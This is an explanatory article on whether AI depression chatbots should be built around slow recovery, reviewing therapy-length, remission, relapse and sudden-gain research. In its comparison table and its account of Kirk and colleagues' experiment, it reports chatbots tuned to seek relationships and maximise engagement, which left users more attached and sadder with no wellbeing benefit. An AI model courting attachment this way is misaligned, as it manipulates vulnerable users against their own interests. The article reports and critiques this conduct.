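# Should AI mental health companions be built around slow recovery from depression?

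## What would it mean to build a depression chatbot around slow recovery?

A depression chatbot is a program that talks with people who feel depressed, usually by text, to ease their depression. Some people argue that designers should build these chatbots around slow recovery. Such a chatbot would tell users that getting better takes months, track their progress over that time, and avoid promising quick relief or endless company. The proposal depends on beliefs about how fast depression lifts, which researchers can check. It also depends on the meaning of "recovery", a word researchers use in more than one sense.

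### How trials score depression

Trials of therapy and of chatbots commonly measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) turned the nine diagnostic criteria for major depression into nine questions about the past two weeks. The questions cover low mood, loss of interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite, self-blame, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 0 to 4 means minimal symptoms, 5 to 9 mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. Kroenke and his colleagues chose these cut points partly because clinicians can remember them.

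A questionnaire score can't diagnose depression on its own. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients in that research without seeing their scores. Of the 103 who had scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. A clinician can tell these groups apart by talking to the patients, but a chatbot that relies on the questionnaire can't.

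Researchers then need rules for what counts as getting better. *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2026) uses two common ones. A patient responds when the score has fallen by at least half since the start, and reaches remission when it drops below 5. Someone who goes from 22 to 11 has therefore responded but still has moderate depression. The study followed 7,161 American adults who started at 10 or above and had therapy by video or phone. At some point in treatment, 67.9% responded and 45.6% reached remission. The gap was much wider among people who started in the severe band: 64.9% responded, but only 27.9% reached remission.

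Suppose a woman named Ruth fills in the questionnaire. She gives herself 3 points each for low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, 2 each for loss of interest, self-blame and concentration, 1 for appetite and 0 for the last two questions. Her total is 16, which counts as moderately severe depression. If she later scores 11, she has improved by five points but has not responded. At 8 she has responded, and at 4 she is in remission.

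If Ruth's score climbs back to 11 the following year, she has probably relapsed. *Attentional Control as a Predictor of Response to Psychological Treatment for Depression*, a small study of patients in the English health service, defines relapse as a rise of at least 5 points that takes someone in remission to 10 or more. Five points is the study's threshold for reliable change, meaning a change too big to put down to measurement error, so a rise from 8 to 11 would not count. The study defines remission as any score below 10, so Ruth would have reached it at 8. Two trials can report very different remission rates for the same patients because they use different cutoffs.

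"Recovery" is even harder to define. de Zwart, Jeronimus and de Jonge (2018), in *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse and recurrence*, reviewed definitions that experts agreed on in 1991. Those define remission as a fairly brief period without significant symptoms, and recovery as a remission that has lasted long enough for the episode to be over. Across 56 studies, the reviewers found no particular length of time that separates the two. The risk of becoming depressed again falls gradually the longer people stay well. They also cite research in which patients' own judgement of whether they were in remission differed considerably from the official definition. So "recovery takes months" could mean months to lose the symptoms or months of staying well afterwards. Advocates of slow recovery mostly mean the first, in the everyday sense of going from depressed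 to well.

Many people recover from depression without any treatment. de Zwart and colleagues cite a general-population study in which half of depressive episodes had ended after 8 to 12 weeks. A chatbot company that reports only its users' before-and-after scores will therefore take credit for some improvement that would have happened anyway, which is why trials need a comparison group. Often this is a waitlist group, whose members get the treatment only after the trial ends. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) includes the abstract of a trial that randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to either a wellbeing app called Flourish or a waitlist for six weeks. This design accounts for natural improvement, but it cannot show whether the app works better than some other form of attention.

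Trials usually report the difference between groups as an effect size, which is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect size of 0.3 is a difference of 1.5 points.

### Four kinds of chatbot

The oldest kind of chatbot is scripted, which means that people write its lines in advance and rules select which one comes next. Designers can read everything a user might see, so they can easily give everyone the same message about how long recovery takes. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026), a study of progress tracking in mental health chatbots, recounts that newer products instead use large language models, which compose each reply afresh and make the conversation more personal.

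Some of these newer products, such as Slingshot AI's Ash, are purpose-built for mental health. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) gives three minimum conditions for that label. Developers must train the underlying model further on mental health concerns, and they must add safeguards and tests specific to mental health. When they train the model by rewarding good replies, the rewards must also reflect health improvement and clinical appropriateness, "in addition to or instead of" how much people use the product or how satisfied they are. Because the definition includes "in addition to", a company could meet it and still reward its model for keeping people talking. Three of the paper's four authors work for Slingshot AI.

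General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are different because their makers built them for nearly any task, and users brought their troubles to them. Researchers have not settled whether a specialised product does more good than one of these. Kuta, Novak and Zidkova (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, set up a three-week pilot with 147 participants to compare a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot and no intervention.

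The product of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI is a relationship with a friend, partner or character. General assistants have become less distinct from these apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on how far they behave as if they want a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

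### How many people use them for support

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support run from about a tenth to a third, and much of the spread comes from how the surveys word the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the emotional support figure at one in five for adults under 30. For adults overall, Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports 22% in September 2025, but that includes anyone who had ever used AI this way, and only half of them had done so in the past 30 days.

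The highest figure comes from Britain, where Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The question was broad, and only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. A design rule that applies only to purpose-built apps will miss most of these conversations.

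People in severe distress are more likely to use chatbots for mental health support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63% had told nobody, so if it gives them a wrong idea of how long depression lasts, the people around them won't know to correct it.

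Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% think they do more to help, and 33% are not sure.

### Three claims in one proposal

"Build it around slow recovery" bundles together three pieces of advice:

1. Tell users that recovery takes months.
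2. Judge progress over months, not over a conversation or a week.
3. Do not optimise the product for time spent or for instant relief.

A designer can adopt any of these three claims without the others. A companion app could adopt the first because telling users that recovery will take months also helps sell annual subscriptions. A six-week course could follow the third and reject the first. The first claim needs evidence about how people recover and what they do with that information, the second about measurement, and the third about whether the things a company can easily maximise are good for its users.

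Suppose Ruth opens an app at eleven at night and types that she has felt flat for two months and wants it to stop. Three companies could build quite different products to answer her.

| | Slow recovery | Quick fix | Engagement-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first reply tells her about time | Many people need weeks or months, and bad days along the way are normal | Ten minutes from now she can feel better | Nothing, except that the chatbot will always be there |
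| What the app measures | PHQ-9 now and every two weeks, with the trend over months | Her mood out of ten before and after the exercise | Whether she comes back tomorrow, and for how long |
| How the conversation ends | One small plan for the next day, then goodnight | Congratulations on going from 3 to 5 | Another question, and a message in the morning to say it missed her |

The quick-fix column is a caricature, but language models do tend somewhat in that direction. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) examines counselling dialogues in which a model writes both the patient's and the counsellor's parts. The researchers had to add instructions to stop the simulated patients from recovering on cue as the conversation nears its end. One tells the model not to treat "a few supportive responses as sufficient for substantial emotional recovery". Another allows a conversation to end with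 partial relief while much of the distress remains. The patients are invented, and the instructions slow recovery over several exchanges, not months. But a model that has learned to write tidy endings could easily do the same with a real user.

Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to the engagement-driven column. They adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, with more or less humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. In the experiment, 2,028 British adults chatted with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the more distant versions. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions nonetheless grew more attached and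 reported more sadness when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. The participants were a cross-section of the public, not people with depression, so we can't tell from this result what would happen to Ruth. It does show that how much people enjoy a first conversation is a poor guide to how a month of conversations will affect them.

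### Two rival views

One objection is that a good chatbot should need only brief use. On this view, it has a few useful skills to teach, such as testing a harsh thought or planning one worthwhile activity a day, and its job is done once a person has learned them. Telling her to expect months might only discourage her. The best support for this view comes from *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026), a randomised trial of an AI-powered app among 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Over six months, access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm, even though use was high only in the first month and then declined. Women with access were also more likely to seek ordinary psychotherapy, though this did not explain most of the gain. The trial shows that people can benefit from an app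 they mostly stop using, which counts against the view that a chatbot must stay for months. But it did not assign some women to brief use and others to long use, so it does not show that they would have done worse by continuing.

The other objection is that no single pace is right for everyone. Forand and colleagues contrast dose-response research with the good-enough level model. Dose-response research relates the number of sessions to the amount of improvement, usually on the assumption that patients improve at roughly similar rates. In the good-enough level model, each person improves at their own rate until they reach a level that suits them. A review they cite found recommended treatment lengths ranging from 4 to 26 sessions. Among their own patients, 75.8% of those in very good or excellent health responded, compared with 63.2% of those in fair or poor health. A chatbot that tells all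 of these patients to expect recovery to take months will be too pessimistic for some and too optimistic for others.

An app could not set the right pace for each person from a sign-up form and would have to revise it as their symptom scores came in. Among patients who had still not responded after 24 sessions, Forand and colleagues found that only the early course of symptoms predicted who would respond later, and that nothing they knew about the patients at the start did.

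The three positions lead to different responses if Ruth, who started at 16, scores 15 after six weeks. A designer committed to slow recovery could tell her that it is still early. One who believes in short tools would conclude that this tool has had enough time to work and that she should try something else. The third would want to see the scores in between before telling her anything.

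## How many sessions of therapy does it take to improve?

Researchers usually measure the length of therapy in sessions, and their best-known estimate is that about half of patients measurably improve by session 8 and about 75% by session 26. It comes from a 1986 paper by the psychologists Howard, Kopta, Krause and Orlinsky, who treated sessions like doses of a drug and asked how many patients needed. They drew on 2,431 cases from 15 studies, according to *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies* (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019). *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* (De Geest and Meganck, 2019) recounts that Howard's group thought these figures could guide decisions about where to cap treatment. The group did not claim that therapy could achieve nothing more after that point.

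### The curve behind the eight-session figure

Howard's group used probit analysis, a statistical method that relates a dose to a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome was whether a patient had met a definition of improvement fixed in advance. One way to picture the method is to give every patient a threshold, the number of sessions that person needs before counting as improved. Many people have low thresholds and a few have very high ones. Taking logarithms pulls in that long tail, and the method then assumes that the logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of patients who have improved by session n is

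P(n) = Φ(a + b ln n)

Here ln n is the natural logarithm of n, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The numbers a and b set the curve's position and steepness, and Howard's two percentages determine them. Half of a bell curve lies below 0, so a + b ln 8 = 0. Three quarters of it lies below 0.674, so a + b ln 26 = 0.674. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b × 1.179 = 0.674, so b is about 0.57 and a is about -1.19. Two rounded percentages show the shape of the curve that Howard's group fitted, but only approximately.

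| Sessions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 26 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share improved | 12% | 21% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 86% |

Each doubling of the number of sessions adds about 0.40 to the figure inside the brackets. Near the middle of the curve, this raises the share of patients who improve by 15 percentage points. Going from four sessions to eight adds those 15 points, but the next 15 take eight more sessions. Going from 26 sessions to 52 takes another six months of weekly therapy and adds only 11 points. On this curve it would take about 75 sessions for 90% of patients to improve.

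The dose-response curve counts the people who have crossed a threshold for improvement. It would flatten even if every session were equally useful to a patient, because people with low thresholds cross first and those who remain have high ones. The flattening therefore doesn't show that each session does a patient less good than the one before, although Robinson and colleagues describe the dose-response model in roughly those terms.

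### Later estimates

Later researchers mostly found that it takes more than eight sessions for half of patients to improve. Hansen, Lambert and Forman (2002), in *The psychotherapy dose-response effect and its implications for treatment delivery services*, put the consensus at 13 to 18 sessions. On the reconstructed curve, 61% to 68% of patients would have improved by then. In the clinical trials they reviewed, between 57.6% and 67.2% of patients improved within an average of 12.7 sessions.

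Few patients outside trials get that much therapy. In a national database of more than 6,000 patients, Hansen and colleagues also found that the average patient had fewer than five sessions and only about 20% improved. They concluded that most patients don't get enough therapy. That may well be true, but the database can't prove it, since some people may have left after two sessions because therapy wasn't helping, and would have gained nothing from ten more.

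Robinson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of routine care, excluding trials in which researchers assigned people to treatments. They defined the "optimal dose" as a range that starts at the session by which half of the people who will respond have done so, and ends where response rates stop rising. Estimates fell between 4 and 26 sessions, and between 4 and 6 for guided self-help, in which people work through structured material with light support from a practitioner. More than half of the studies took place in university counselling or training centres, whose clients tend to be young, and only five adjusted adequately for other differences between patients.

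Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as improvement. Some required only reliable change. Others also required the patient's score to move from the range typical of patients into the range typical of the general population, a standard called reliable and clinically significant improvement. In five studies from training clinics, it took 7 to 14 sessions for half of clients to meet the first standard and 11 to 19 to meet the second. In a sixth study, the figures were 42 and 54, but all the patients saw the same therapist, two thirds of them also had a personality disorder, and the clinic set no limit on sessions.

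Recovery time also depends on the type of symptom. Robinson and colleagues describe a 1994 study that sorted symptoms into three groups. Half of patients recovered from acute distress within 5 sessions, and half recovered from chronic symptoms within 14. Fewer than half had recovered from long-standing problems of character after 52. Someone whose low mood began after a redundancy and someone who has felt worthless since childhood could both score 16 on the PHQ-9, so a single estimate of how long therapy takes would be wrong for at least one of them.

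### How steady progress can produce a flattening curve

In *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006) found that people who had twelve sessions of therapy were less likely to improve than people who had one, the opposite of what we would expect if more sessions produced more improvement. They studied 1,868 clients of British primary care services who had attended between 1 and 12 sessions and had agreed with their therapist when to stop. Among the 1,472 whose scores were in the clinical range at the start, 88% of those who came once made a reliable and clinically significant improvement, compared with 62% of those who came twelve times.

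Barkham and colleagues explain this result with the good-enough level model, in which people leave therapy once they have improved enough, so slow improvers stay the longest. It would therefore be odd to conclude that therapy makes people worse. In the dose-response model, by contrast, the length of therapy determines how much people improve.

To see how this could produce a curve like Howard's, suppose 100 people start therapy and each will stop once their PHQ-9 score has fallen by 9 points. Suppose also that each person who improves does so at a steady rate.

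| Clients | Points lost per session | Session at which they have lost 9 points | Share of all clients finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 6 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 18 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | Never | 90% |

Forty people finish in the first three sessions, 30 in the next three, and only 20 in the twelve after that. If people who finish stay at their new level, the average score across all 100 drops by 1.75 points a session at first, then by 0.55, and by only 0.1 after session 6. A researcher looking at the averages might report that therapy does little after six sessions, even though the 20 slow improvers improve exactly as much in session 15 as in session 2.

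Suppose Ruth is one of those 20. Her score starts at 16 and falls to 13 after six weekly sessions. An app that compared her with the average would indicate that the useful part of her treatment was over, when she is only a third of the way to the 7 she will reach at session 18. Real patients rarely improve at a steady rate, and some have sudden gains, but the averages would be misleading in the same way.

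The same 100 people show why researchers can disagree about whether longer therapy works better. If the ten who never change give up after session 20, then everyone who had a shorter course improved and nobody who had 20 sessions did, so long therapy looks useless. If those ten give up after session 2 instead, the shortest treatments have the worst results and longer therapy seems to work better, even though each client's outcome is the same in both cases.

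Something similar seems to happen in real data. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) pooled five studies of the link between the number of sessions and improvement. The average correlation was -0.24, but the plausible range ran from -0.70 to 0.36, so it could be negative, positive or zero. Longer treatments went with less improvement in all three studies that included only people whose treatment ended as planned, but with more improvement in the two that also included people who had stopped coming.

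Studies that include only people whose therapy had a planned ending, or only people who filled in a final form, leave out many of those who gave up. National Elf Service's *Do you need more psychotherapy to get better?* raises this problem with a study that found no link between the number of sessions and improvement. In that study, 49,618 patients had no measure after treatment, so their outcomes are unknown. The 88% success rate for clients who came once applies only to people who agreed that one session was enough.

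Other evidence supports the model's main idea that people improve at different speeds. Bone and colleagues found nine studies that compared rates of change, and in all of them, people with shorter treatments improved faster. People who started with worse symptoms also tended to stay in treatment longer, though the link was weak.

The dose-response model still explains part of the data. In *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy*, Stulz, Lutz and colleagues (2013) grouped patients by how long their treatment lasted. Improvement slowed over time within every group, which the 100-client example would not predict, and was slower overall in the longer treatments. Bone and colleagues conclude that therapists should plan length flexibly within the limits that dose-response studies suggest, since most people who improve do so within those limits. For a chatbot, that would mean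 giving a range and revising it as scores come in.

### What 7,161 patients add

Forand and colleagues (August 2026) could track this process closely because patients filled in the PHQ-9 before 95% of their sessions. Therapists chose their own methods, and the researchers followed each patient for up to 48 sessions or a year.

| | First response | First remission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who reached it | 67.9% | 45.6% |
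| Median session, among those who reached it | 6 | 8 |
| Reached by session 12, among those who ever did | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| Reached by session 24, among those who ever did | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Still there at their last session, among those who ever reached it | 66% | 59% |

The figures in the lower rows make the results look better than they were because they exclude patients who never responded or never reached remission. Of all 7,161 patients, about 56%, a slim majority, had responded by session 12, and about 32% had reached remission. Almost a third never responded during the observation period.

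Many patients later lost the improvement. Of those who responded, 81% were still in care at least four sessions later, and 53% still met the standard for response. The figures for remission were 74% and 45%. Multiplying the first and last rows of the table gives about 45% of all patients in response at their last session and about 27% in remission.

The gap between 67.9% and 45% comes partly from counting first responses. Depression scores go up and down from week to week, and someone who fills in a form before every session has many chances to record one unusually good week. A patient who starts at 14 and scores 7 once counts as having responded by this definition, even if she is back at 13 a fortnight later. The median of six sessions therefore measures when people first had a good score, which may be well before they were reliably better.

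Forand and colleagues also found that no single patient characteristic made a large difference to the chance of responding to therapy, but together they did. They used their model to estimate this chance for three hypothetical patients. A patient with moderate depression, mild anxiety, one diagnosis and good health had an estimated 81% chance of responding within 12 sessions. The chance was 57% for a patient with the most common characteristics in the study, and 47% for one with severe depression and anxiety, suicidal thoughts, a trauma-related disorder, chronic pain and poor health.

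The authors' affiliations include Two Chairs, a San Francisco therapy company that employs Forand and has a commercial interest in showing that its kind of therapy works. The authors acknowledge that the therapists were trained in measurement-based care and that fewer patients than usual dropped out, so results elsewhere may be worse.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of therapy from recovery that would have happened anyway. People who seek therapy have often been depressed for a while already, so they are probably less likely than other depressed people to recover naturally within a few weeks. But people also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and symptoms usually ease after that point even without treatment.

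### Why session counts in routine care don't show cause

De Geest and Meganck report a criticism that applies to most of this research. Studies of dose have confused the question of whether different people need different amounts of therapy with the question of whether similar people would do better with more of it. Records from ordinary clinics can help answer the first question but are much weaker evidence on the second, because patients and therapists decide when to stop based partly on how the patient is doing.

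Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*, compare this to drug trials in which doctors can raise the dose. Patients who are not getting better receive more of the drug, so high doses are associated with poor results even if the drug works. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as severity at the start, but not for those they never recorded, such as a supportive sister or a new job.

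Payne and colleagues discuss a partial solution for trials that randomly offer therapy to some people and not to others. Suppose the people offered therapy attend 8 sessions on average and end up 4 points less depressed than the rest. If the offer helps only through the sessions people attend, each session reduced depression by about half a point. Because the offer was random, people's choices about when to leave don't distort the comparison. But the researcher has to assume beforehand how the benefit changes from session to session. Half a point per session is right only if the eighth session helps as much as the first, which is one of the things we want to find out.

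Payne and colleagues also surveyed clinical researchers who plan trials and found that they lack the evidence to decide how many sessions to include.

### Trials that assign the amount of therapy

The most direct test is to assign people at random to shorter or longer treatment. *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression* (Barkham, Rees and colleagues, 1996) analysed 212 depressed clients assigned to either 8 or 16 sessions. Bone and colleagues report that by session 8 of that study, more people in the eight-session group had recovered from their depressive symptoms than in the sixteen-session group, although both groups had received the same amount of therapy by then. The difference did not appear on a measure of problems with other people.

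Because clients were randomly assigned to the groups, quick improvers can't have chosen the shorter course. Perhaps clients and therapists work faster when the end is near. De Geest and Meganck reviewed 28 studies of time limits and found evidence that a limit puts pressure on therapy and changes what patients expect, sometimes helpfully and sometimes not. Some therapists told interviewers that a limit kept them from exploring a patient's problems in depth. If a deadline speeds up improvement, telling users that recovery takes months might slow theirs. One old trial is weak evidence for this, but advocates of slow recovery should take the possibility seriously.

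The wider body of trials provides little firm evidence. *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* (Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2023) found only 19 randomised trials that compared shorter and longer versions of the same therapy. The trials had 3,447 participants in total, and the reviewers judged every trial to be at high risk of bias. Three trials compared 8 with 16 sessions for depression, but two of them did not report their results in a form the reviewers could use. Only one of the 19 trials reported on serious harms.

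The most extreme comparison came from Finland, where 229 people with depression or anxiety had psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past experience and unconscious feelings shape a person's difficulties. One group was due to have 20 sessions over 20 weeks and the other 468 over three years. Juul and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in symptoms or daily functioning when the longer treatment ended. Twenty sessions may have been enough for most of these people, or the longer course may have helped some and not others, which would not show in an average.

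The frequency of sessions may matter more than their number, at least for how quickly people improve. In *Long-term outcomes of once weekly v. twice weekly sessions*, Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues (2024) followed for two years 200 Dutch adults with major depression, whom they had randomly assigned to sessions once or twice a week, with a maximum of 20 in both groups. Six months after the start, the twice-weekly group had improved more, with a moderate effect size of 0.55, and faster. Sixteen of them had dropped out, compared with 32 in the weekly group.

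The advantage then faded. At nine months the twice-weekly group was 3.17 points ahead on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. At two years the gap was 1.46 points and could easily have been due to chance. The two groups were equally likely to relapse. By two years 37.5% of participants had not returned the questionnaire, so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit. Still, the trial suggests that holding sessions closer together mainly speeds up improvement. It also shows that the time people take to recover depends partly on how a clinic schedules sessions.

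### Software without sessions

A therapy session has a beginning and an end, a therapist who has set aside the hour, and usually a week afterwards in which to try something out. Ruth might send a chatbot three messages on Monday and eighty on Thursday night, then nothing for nine days. Howard's curve describes therapy sessions, so we can't apply it to Ruth by counting each of those exchanges as a session. We would need studies of chatbots to find out whether minutes, days or messages measure dose any better.

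Weeks are easier to apply to a chatbot than sessions. If Forand's patients came about once a week, half of those who responded had their first good score within about six weeks. A chatbot that told everyone to expect no improvement for months would therefore be wrong about many of them, but promising recovery in six weeks would be wrong about more, since most of the 7,161 patients had not reached remission even once by session 12.

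Guided self-help is probably the treatment most similar to a chatbot that teaches skills, and its range of 4 to 6 sessions suggests a course of weeks. Internet-based therapy is also similar. Juul and colleagues describe a Canadian trial with 434 participants that compared 8 and 12 weeks of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test their thoughts and change their habits. Some participants also got three booster sessions, which improved symptoms and daily functioning. A designer could copy that format with a short course and a few later check-ins, though this is one trial at high risk of bias and its participants were not talking to a chatbot.

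Planned endings are harder for apps to copy. In therapy research, the apparent link between length and improvement can reverse depending on whether researchers count only planned endings. Most apps have no planned endings, because people simply stop opening them. A company that sees that Ruth stopped using its app after three weeks can't tell whether she felt well enough to stop or decided the app was useless. If it then compares her with users who stayed for six months, it repeats the mistake in the session research, with even less information about why people left.

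The app could agree on a stopping point with Ruth at the start, such as two PHQ-9 scores under 5 taken two weeks apart, and ask for one last score if she leaves sooner. It should be careful about setting a date for that point. De Geest and Meganck describe interviews with American therapists whose clients often assumed that the number of sessions their insurer had approved was the number they needed to be cured. In the same way, Ruth could easily assume that a progress bar marked "week 3 of 12" shows how long she will take to recover.

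## Does one person's recovery run slowly and steadily?

Recovery probably isn't slow and steady for most people. Many people with depression improve in one or two large steps, slip back after improving, or hardly change at all, whereas a progress bar suggests that Ruth will improve a little every week. Averages over thousands of patients look smooth because the jumps and setbacks happen in different weeks for different people.

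### Depression without treatment

Whiteford, Harris and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating remission from untreated major depression*, estimated that 23% of adults in primary care with untreated depression reach remission within three months, 32% within six and 53% within twelve. Remission here means that people no longer qualified for the diagnosis or scored below a questionnaire's cutoff. The estimates come from a model built on 19 studies of people who were waiting for treatment or not receiving any. They caution that the estimates may not apply to severe depression, because the studies may have included too many mild and moderate cases.

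In *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?*, Hides, Chan and colleagues (2022) pooled the waitlist groups of 16 trials and found a lower remission rate of 12.5% after 4 to 12 weeks, with a plausible range of 8% to 18%.

Both estimates are far below the general-population figure from de Zwart and colleagues' review, in which half of depressive episodes had ended after 8 to 12 weeks. Part of the gap probably comes from when researchers start counting. If every month ten people in a town become depressed for two months and ten others for twenty, half of all new episodes end within two months. But on any given day, about 20 people are in short episodes and 200 are in long ones. If a researcher recruits all 220 that day, only 18% will be well two months later, made up of the 20 people in short episodes and 20 whose long episodes were nearly over.

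Chatbot users probably resemble the people this researcher meets, since few open the app on the first day of an episode. Ruth had already felt flat for two months. *Describing the longitudinal course of major depression using Markov models*, which combines Canadian national surveys, found that many episodes are brief but that recovery becomes less likely the longer an episode has lasted. An app would at least have to ask Ruth how long she has been depressed to give her an honest estimate.

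### How often depression returns

The risk of another episode depends heavily on whom researchers follow. *Recurrence and chronicity of major depressive disorder and their risk indicators* (ten Have, de Graaf and colleagues, 2018) used a representative sample of Dutch adults. Of 746 people who had recovered from depression, 4.3% had another episode within 5 years, 13.4% within 10 and 27.1% within 20.

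People who see a doctor about depression do much worse. *Depression care trajectories and associations with subsequent depressive episode* found that 28% of patients in Norwegian general practice had another episode within a year. It also cites a Dutch study in which about half of patients did so within a year of remission. These studies define recurrence differently, which explains some of the variation, but patients in general practice have also usually been ill enough to seek help.

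Among people who have been in hospital, moving in and out of depression is the most common pattern. *Stability of remission rates in a 3-year follow-up* tracked 784 former inpatients. Over the three years, 52% went in and out of remission, only 36% stayed in remission from discharge to the end, and 12% never reached it. The overall remission rate looked fairly stable despite this movement, at 62% after one year, 59% after two and 69% after three.

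*Reconsidering the prognosis of major depressive disorder* reports the bleakest figures. Only 17% of patients had recovered and 55% had chronic episodes when the analysis used a longer follow-up and looked beyond the narrow diagnosis of major depression. Most of the 903 patients came from specialist or primary care, and 71% had at least one other disorder. In the general population, ten Have and colleagues found that 12% of currently depressed people developed a chronic episode over six years. A chatbot with millions of users will talk to people from both groups.

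### Sudden gains

The psychologists Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis reported in *Sudden gains and critical sessions in cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (1999) that many patients improved greatly between one session and the next. These patients' scores on the Beck Depression Inventory dropped by an average of 11 points, which was half of their total improvement. They were still less depressed than the other patients 18 months after treatment.

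Wiedemann, Thew and colleagues (2020), in *suddengains*, set out the three criteria that Tang and DeRubeis proposed for a sudden gain:

1. The drop is large in absolute terms, originally at least 7 points on the Beck inventory.
2. It is at least 25% of the previous score.
3. It is large compared with the person's usual ups and downs.

To check for ordinary ups and downs, researchers compare the three scores before the drop with the three after it:

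M(before) − M(after) > 2.776 × √[(s²(before) + s²(after)) / 2]

M is the average of three scores and s is their standard deviation. The number 2.776 comes from a standard test of whether two small sets of scores differ.

Suppose Ruth fills in the PHQ-9 questionnaire every week. It is reasonable to count only drops of at least 5 points, the threshold for reliable change. Here are two ways her scores could go.

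| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain | 16 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Ordinary ups and downs | 16 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 15 | 9 |

In both rows Ruth's score falls from 17 to 10 after week 3, a drop of 7 points or 41%. In the top row her average falls from 16 to 10. Each set of three scores has a standard deviation of 1, so a fall of more than 2.8 points is enough. In the bottom row her average falls by only 3.3 points, and her scores vary so much that it would have to fall by more than 8.9. An app that congratulated Ruth in week 4 would be responding to the same drop in both cases. It would need another week or two of scores to distinguish them.

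Researchers count a sudden gain as reversed if the person later loses half of it. For Ruth, that would mean any later score of 14 or more.

Sudden gains are common and can come very early. Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) report in *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* that about 40% of depressed patients have one during therapy. Masterson, Gilbody and colleagues studied 40 adults in behavioural activation, a therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities, and found that 42.5% had a sudden gain, typically right after the second session.

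People who have sudden gains also tend to do better afterwards. *A meta-analysis of sudden gains in psychotherapy* (Shalom and Aderka, 2020) combined 50 studies with 6,355 participants, who had various disorders. Those with sudden gains had outcomes 0.68 standard deviations better at the end of treatment and 0.61 better at follow-up. Some of that difference is the sudden gain itself, because a person whose score has just dropped by 11 points is already well ahead of the others.

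### Sudden gains without therapy

Sudden gains also happen to people who get no treatment, so a chatbot company can't treat them as proof that its product works. Kelly, Roberts and Bottonari (2007), in *Non-treatment-related sudden gains in depression*, asked 60 depressed students who were not in treatment to fill in a questionnaire every week for nine weeks. Sudden gains occurred in 60% of the students, and more than half of the gains reversed before the study ended. Students with sudden gains finished less depressed than the others but were no more likely to be in remission. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 40% in therapy, because Kelly and colleagues used a slightly different test to rule out ordinary ups and downs, and half of the students had been depressed for seven weeks or less.

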